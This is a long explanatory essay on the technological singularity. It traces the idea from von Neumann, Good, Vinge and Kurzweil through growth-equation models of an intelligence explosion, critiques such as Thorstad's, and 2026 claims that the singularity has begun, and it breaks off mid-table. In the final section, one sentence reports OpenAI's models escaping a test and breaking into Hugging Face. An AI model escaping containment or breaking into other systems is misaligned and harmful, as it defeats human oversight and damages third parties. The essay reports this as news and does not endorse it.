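# The technological singularity and whether AI should be feared or embraced

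## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven technological change goes beyond what humans can predict or control. In the usual version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) more intelligent than themselves, that AI builds a better one, and before long humans neither control events nor understand them. Writers have used the word for at least three different things. Much of the dispute over whether the singularity will come, or has already begun, as several AI leaders said in 2026, depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

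The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no proper value. For example, in y = 1/x, y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value when x is zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density would become infinite and the known laws of physics no longer apply. Around that centre is the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Discussions of technology have borrowed two different ideas from these uses, growth without limit and a boundary that nobody can see past.

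### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who had helped found game theory and modern computing, recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning thinking machines. "Essential singularity" also has a technical sense in mathematics: near such a point, a function of complex numbers varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas 1/x simply grows in size near zero. Whether von Neumann had this sense in mind is unknown. His 1955 essay in *Fortune*, *Can We Survive Technology?*, blamed the coming crisis on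 lack of room. It argued that industry had stayed safe since the eighteenth century by spreading over more of the globe, and that no room was left to expand.

The British statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the idea of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

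Good was mostly hopeful. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good proposed that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but added that the sign of the number was uncertain. The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

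Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, coined the phrase "technological singularity". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traced it to a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short opinion piece for the magazine Omni, published in January 1983, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The idea came partly from a problem in writing fiction. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to recognise the world.

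In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to an intelligence greater than human: computers might become "awake" and superhuman, large networks and their users might do so together, people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Any of these would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. Vinge compared this step with the rise of humankind. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would lead to a state where, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded".

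Vinge found both earlier accounts incomplete. Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence but not what Vinge saw as its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

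The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently alters human life. Under what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, each technology helps people make the next one, so progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the century's ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the old rate, they add up to 20,460 years of progress.

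Kurzweil presents Good and Vinge as forerunners and prints a passage from each above his own account. The quotation from Good ends at the words about the last invention, with a full stop where Good had put the condition that the machine be docile. (Good had also left the condition out when restating the claim in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, so Kurzweil was not the first to lose it.)

In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the event in which people merge with AI, through tiny devices that connect the brain to layers of virtual neurons in remote computers. He had also predicted such a merger in the 2005 book, but there he defined the singularity by the pace of change. He now also says outright that the term is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

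### Three meanings that pull apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who favored I. J. Good's view, complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Leading advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
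| Event horizon | Minds better than human will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Only an equal mind can foresee what a superhuman mind will do, so nobody can predict anything about the time after it arrives | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds are better at making minds cleverer, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots far past the human level before physics stops it | Good, Yudkowsky |

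The core claims are compatible. A person can believe that change is speeding up, that it will lead to minds better than ours, and that such minds will improve themselves and make the world very strange. But the strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the long steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such prediction. The forecast also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because Moore's law reflects the work of human engineers, and machines that think at the speed of transistors would not keep to the same pace.

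Kurzweil is very nearly this forecaster. His 2005 chapter says that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain, and it describes intelligence spreading from Earth through the matter of the universe. If Vinge is right about the wall, nobody can know enough to make such predictions.

Vinge and Kurzweil still disagree less than it first appears. Both gave dates for the singularity. They differ over whether anyone can describe what comes afterwards, and neither is consistent about that. In his 1993 essay, Vinge speculates at some length about a world after the singularity in which minds copy and merge pieces of themselves and the idea of a separate self weakens. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity. The strong event-horizon claim also seems overstated.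 Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, arguing that to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. That is true, but a spectator who could not guess any of its moves could still have bet sensibly on who would win.

The accelerating-change meaning has its own problem, because an exponential curve has no special point. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive, but the knee's apparent position depends on how the graph is drawn, and it moves when the same curve is plotted over a longer period. Growth that reaches infinity on a finite date follows a different equation. Kurzweil concedes that the rates stay finite and says that the break in history will exist from the standpoint of people with unenhanced minds. So even for Kurzweil, a failure of human understanding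 makes this a singularity, as in the horizon meaning.

None of the three meanings requires humans to merge with machines. Change could accelerate, the future could become unpredictable, and machines could redesign themselves without being connected to human brains. Vinge allowed for merger as one of four routes. Kurzweil relies on it to argue that people will not be left behind, because they will become more intelligent fast enough to adapt. That argument works only if brains improve as fast as machines do. Doubting that they will is an objection to Kurzweil's future but not to Good's argument. Vinge found the prospect of merger less comforting. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been.

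### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three other terms are often used in place of "the singularity", and each means something more limited. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes a level of ability at which an AI system matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some set the bar higher. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, Kurzweil counts a system as AGI only when it equals the best human experts in every field, which no single person has ever done.

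AGI need not bring a singularity in any sense. In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by reproduction. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice as much. Vinge likewise saw "little doubt" that superhuman machines would soon follow human-level ones. Good and Vinge were both guessing how far apart the two levels are, and the argument that AGI would lead to anything more dramatic depends heavily on that guess.

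A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good's earlier term, ultraintelligence, meant roughly the same thing. Superintelligence is also a level of ability, so one that took a century to develop, with people following each step, would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind that speed alone does not produce. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

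Recursive self-improvement is a process in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which are then used to do the same. Good encountered the idea in a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. He replied that the machine could avoid this by gradually improving itself with new equipment. In Yudkowsky's terms, the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to nine more in total and the chain dies out; above 1, it does not die out by itself. A company whose AI helps write the next AI therefore has recursive self-improvement, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop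 is the fastest because each round only requires training a new model, and the chip production loop is the slowest because each round requires new factories.

People blur these distinctions in everyday usage. The Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had "singularity" in its name but called what it was trying to influence "the intelligence explosion".

### The predicted dates

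| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, leading to an explosion | "More probable than not" before 2001 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human, by any of four routes | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | A computer that passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | The singularity | Around 2045 |

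The Turing test checks whether a machine can converse by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil says the 2029 date comes from a 1999 book. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* reported the 2045 date in October 2005, and Kurzweil has not changed either date. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, which is close to Vinge's window.

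Good's date passed without anyone building the machine. Vinge gave his range of years in response to a jibe from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. Vinge had just predicted the singularity within another thirty, and he named calendar years so that no one could accuse him of letting the deadline slide. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so he was using the accelerating-change school's method to date the event horizon he predicted.

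Kurzweil expects a machine that passes the test in 2029 to be already well beyond the best humans in most fields. By Good's reasoning, the explosion should follow soon after, but Kurzweil expects the curve to continue as before and to have multiplied the power of human minds by many millions sixteen years later, in 2045.

### A world that speeds up and then levels off

If AI made scientific discovery ten times faster within a few years, and the pace then held steady, each decade would bring about as much discovery as a century does now. Would that be a singularity?

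If the pace of change rose tenfold by 2030 and then levelled off, there would be something like a singularity in the accelerating-change sense while the pace was rising. The core claim, that change accelerates, would hold during that period, but the strong claim, that change follows a smooth exponential, would fail because the pace levelled off. On Kurzweil's schedule, the pace doubles every decade, so a tenfold rise takes about 33 years. This world would therefore be ahead of his schedule until roughly 2059 and then fall further and further behind it.

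Whether the event-horizon meaning applies depends on what sort of machine did the work. Forecasting would suffer in any case, since looking ten years ahead would be about as hard as picturing the present day was in 1926. But a clever visitor from 1926 could learn, with patience, how a mobile phone works. If the machines are weakly superhuman, equivalent to a great many quick researchers with minds of a familiar kind, people could still understand what had happened even though they could not have predicted it. Vinge would probably not have called that a singularity. It is closer to the glut of riches in his 1993 essay than to an event horizon. It also differs from the future he described for a world without a singularity, because progress continues quickly. In his version, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, no machine ever wakes up, and people enjoy a golden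 age that is also the end of progress. If the machines were strongly superhuman and had only run short of experiments to do, there would still be an event horizon, even if progress kept a steady pace.

Under the intelligence-explosion meaning, the answer is no, or at least not yet, because the loop closed and ran for a time but did not sustain itself. The explosion could still come later because, in Forethought's separation of the loops, software improvements might run out while the slower loops through chip design and chip factories were still speeding up. People living on the plateau could not tell at once whether the explosion had failed or was only delayed until construction finished.

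Kurzweil's merger is no nearer in this world unless some of the discoveries are about connecting brains to computers. But the case almost perfectly fits an old definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky rejected that definition because it marks a point on a graph without giving any reason to care about it.

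## The argument that machines will improve themselves explosively

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
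2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

A superintelligence here is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would only be that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

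Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for each "soon", so the conclusion could prove true without feeling like an explosion to the people living through it.

### The case for each premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Both arguments concern only behaviour. The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop objects that no computer program can really understand anything, but this affects the premise only if it also shows that there are things such a program could never do.

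The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Some methods cannot easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction, for example, already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process so that it reliably produces geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would be only as clever as the brain, though it might run faster. Machine learning is easier to extend because engineers can improve the learning method or train the system for longer. A critic who rejects this premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what people can build. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit such a limit.

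The argument depends most on its third premise, which is Good's own step. Suppose a machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it. If it can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later machine can do the same, the 49th machine will be more than 100 times as intelligent as those people. This works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains would continue indefinitely but total only about 21%.

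Chalmers shows that the argument does not need its apparent assumption that intelligence is one thing that can go up or down. The argument works for any ability if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more, and programming skill is a plausible candidate. But in that case the explosion would be in programming skill, and Chalmers leaves open whether skill at biology, warfare or peacemaking would rise with it.

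### The growth equation

Chalmers's premises give a line of ever better machines but say little about how quickly they arrive. Researchers who want dates usually start from a growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

When p = 1, the rate of increase is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. A doubles every 0.69/k units of time for as long as the equation holds. It eventually reaches any finite level but never becomes infinite.

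When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), rises with A. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes less time than the one before by the same factor. Infinitely many of these doubling times add up to a finite time. A therefore passes every finite level before a definite date, at which its graph has a vertical asymptote. With p = 2, for example, the solution is A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which has the same shape as the curve 1/x near x = 0, where mathematicians say it has a singularity.

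| Exponent p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to infinity if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | Never |
| 1 | 100% | Never |
| 1.39 | 76% | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 50% | 2 years |

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple example in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of designing computers. After the first doubling, the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2, which means that S = 4 and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

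The arithmetic is sound, but the later doublings are hard to believe. The twentieth would take two minutes, and in that time the machines would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

### Ord's condition for a true singularity

Toby Ord (2026) presents a result about those two minutes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain took effect immediately, but real AI systems improve in rounds. In each round, a person or an AI system designs a new system, trains it and sets it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

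If each generation takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date, no matter how large the steps are. For example, if capability starts at 2 and squares itself once a year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has 309 digits. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it never reaches a singularity.

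Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and capability to grow without limit over successive generations. The size of each step hardly matters, since adding one unit per generation is enough if the generations shorten as they do in Solomonoff's series. But generation times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total passes ten years after some 12,000 generations and eventually exceeds any finite length of time.

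Even in the continuous version, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. One example is dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. This equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form to one with an asymptote because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Growth of this kind is the normal case when improvement comes in rounds, but among continuous equations it occupies a very narrow band between p = 1 and anything above it.

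Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it capable. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology takes decades. On this view, progress would probably speed up while machines take over from people, settle into exponential growth much faster than today's, and finally level off. Ord still finds this worrying. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, and many of the dangers would come with it.

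### A blow-up in 16.65 months

Using the equation requires an estimate of p. The most prominent attempt is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an explosion modestly, as years of AI progress within months or less, and concentrate on software, the fastest of the feedback loops. They estimate that the computing hardware OpenAI alone already runs could support between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's systems do.

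Their model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is now the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E rises in step with A. The equation then reduces to the earlier one with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, or in other words when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, here called p. The two are easy to mix up, because they come out almost equal when β is close to 1.)

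Chan and colleagues took their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, Chan and colleagues find that nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now.

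Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, extended the calculation to the point where progress becomes infinitely fast. Doubling every 4.5 months means growing at a rate of 0.693/4.5 = 0.154 per month. With an excess of 0.39, the asymptote is 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months away. This assumes that 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by today's growth rate. Because growth is already accelerating, the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assumed, the asymptote moves to 19.00 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months and infinitely fast less than two months later.

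Chan and colleagues say that the equation breaks down in the last two months, and Li and colleagues call their dates illustrations, not forecasts. They also show that the asymptote disappears if there is any fixed delay, even a day, before new software adds to the research workforce. Such a delay is expected because someone has to train and deploy the software first. If this takes three months, the labour available during the next three months depends only on software that already exists. That labour is finite, so it produces finite progress, and the same is true of every three-month period that follows.

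Growth is still very fast with the delay. If the delay is three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain and then a trillionfold one. The proof assumes that all of the feedback passes through the delay, so it would not apply to a system with a second feedback loop that worked instantly.

The model can also represent the defeater that Chalmers thought most likely to stop an explosion, a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. Li and colleagues calculate that partly holding back, by moving a constant share of the AI workforce to other tasks, only postpones the asymptote, but that increasing the share as capability grows can remove it. In their example, diverting 47% of the workforce once software is ten times better than today, and 85% once it is a thousand times better, turns the singularity into ordinary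 exponential growth.

### How far to trust the 0.39

The argument depends on the value of r, which nobody knows well. Across the three research areas, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1. Li and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the first interval and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to the asymptote is 17.3 months, but about 7% take more than ten years because the explosion is very slow when r is barely above 1.

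The estimated λ of 1.40 also looks odd. In Ord's account of the economic theory behind the model, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. A likely reason for the high estimate is that the supply of computing power was also growing quickly in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress credited to extra researchers came from extra chips. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason why r may be too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. Refitting the model with λ held at 1 would presumably change β too, so 0.99 is not a better estimate, but it shows how near the threshold the numbers are.

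Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run. They also count researchers without accounting for ability, though even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If better AI systems are also better scientists, the research workforce becomes more capable than its headcount suggests.

### Allen's complexity brake

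Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the first premise, particularly Kurzweil's date of 2045. They described a "complexity brake", quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), by which understanding the brain gets "harder as we learn more" because every closer look reveals more variation among neurons. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write that software, people must either understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

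The brake may well be real in neuroscience, but AI mostly avoided it by taking the third route. Engineers trained AI systems without needing a theory of the brain, and Chan and colleagues report that these systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Like Allen, Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle, and he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He still thought a learning process could produce it.

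A more general version of the brake still applies. If every discovery in a field makes the next one harder, that is a problem for the third premise, in AI research as much as in neuroscience.

### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, develops that objection. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence but denies that it will then improve explosively. He argues that research gets harder because the easy discoveries are made first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because easy discoveries would be just as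 scarce for the machines.

Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person does not. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

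But falling productivity does not rule out an explosion, because research effort can rise faster than productivity falls. In the chip example, productivity fell 18-fold while chips kept doubling in power about every two years, for some 21 doublings. To keep up that pace, the industry raised its research effort 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip power, so the returns ratio was about 5. This overstates what labour alone can do, because the effort includes spending on equipment. Still, the ratio was well above the threshold of 1 in the field that Thorstad treats as a warning. Chip progress did not explode because chips were not designing chips, and the extra effort had to come from people and money outside the feedback loop.

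The dispute therefore depends on how long r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical and computational limits, but they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Thorstad has a stronger argument on this point, because the singularity he argues against requires growth to continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

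Thorstad's other evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But chess's Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord points out, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

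### Experiments, training runs and other bottlenecks

The third premise could also fail if AI researchers run out of something other than ideas, most likely the computing power (compute) they need for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that the data, though limited, rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

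Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, and could keep speeding them up. But this helps less than it seems to. Suppose a company has enough compute for 50 experiments a month at the scale of its best model, and its researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms. Each of the old experiments now needs half as much compute, but the company can also train a model that is in effect twice as large, and experiments at that scale need as much compute as the old ones did. The company can still run only 50 a month at the new scale, even if it has millions of AI researchers.

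The main question is therefore whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, which counts in favour of an explosion. But some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in little ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data can settle the question, and most of that data would have to come from inside the companies.

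Tasks that machines cannot do are a further bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In reply, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In a simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth reaches a singularity within six years. This finding depends mostly on how quickly automation spreads, and according to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

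Some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and a delay of that kind removes the asymptote in Li and colleagues' model. Outside computing, the waits are longer. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. Intelligence helps an agent choose what to test, but every test takes a fixed time. An agent that always made the best choice finished in 9.4 units of time with digital tests and 902 with physical tests, which each took 100 times as long. The simulation makes the doubtful assumption that a more intelligent agent cannot invent a faster test. Because AI research is mostly digital, the result is less relevant to the third premise than to whether an explosion in AI research would bring similarly rapid progress in biology or engineering.

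### S-curves and the population singularity

Most growth that starts out exponential ends as an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. The simplest version is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the second term slows growth by only 1%, so the ceiling would be hard to detect from measurements at that stage. This is an objection to the third premise only if the ceiling is low. Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, and a curve that flattened a thousand times higher would still be an explosion. But Ord warns that the ceiling might be set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data rather than by the limit of intelligence itself.

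Early measurements cannot show which curve growth in capability is following. Ord shows that if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would be faster than exponential but have no asymptote. Many would still take the first few months as signs of an approaching singularity. It also takes time to tell an explosion from steady growth. Li and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who sees every new idea as it arrives. If each idea improves software by 1%, the observer can confidently tell the two apart after 6.6 months on average, about ten months before the asymptote. If ideas are rarer but each doubles performance, it takes 17.3 months, which leaves less than two months.

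In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population. The curve matched the data closely and rose to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In its simplest form, it makes population inversely proportional to the time left before that date. Starting from the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900, it gives 3.9 billion for 1975, when the true figure was about 4 billion. The curve was therefore still accurate 15 years after it was published, but it later rose far above the actual population. It passes 11 billion in 2008, whereas the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at about that number around 2100. For the start of 2026, it gives more than 200 billion.

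The curve fit well because more people had more ideas, and those ideas helped feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer later found that, over the past million years, population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with p = 2. The fit was evidence that this loop had been running for a very long time, but not that it would continue. Applying Ord's condition in 1960 would have ruled out the predicted date. After 1975, population would have had to double in 26 years, then in 13, then in six and a half to stay on the curve, while children still took about as long as ever to grow up.

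The estimates for AI are the same kind of evidence. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, progress reaches ten times today's pace only if the returns ratio holds while software quality rises several hundredfold. They take that ratio from years when people did the research and the supply of chips was growing fast.

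## Whether the singularity has begun

In 2026 several founders and heads of AI companies said that the singularity had begun. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was the first, saying in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports that he posted this on the social network X, where he also wrote that "2026 is the year of Singularity".

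Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis said after Google's developer conference on 20 May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described progress in AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) as a dress rehearsal. Kahn credits the "foothills" line to a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have used it more than once.

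On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Three days later, a similar remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came out on the podcast Relentless: "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 27 July 2026). Some news outlets presented Musk's post as agreement with Altman, although Musk posted it before Altman's remark came out.

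Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the longest case that the singularity has begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is the text of a lecture he gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. It includes the sentence "The singularity is here".

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Words | Nearest meaning |
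|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear |
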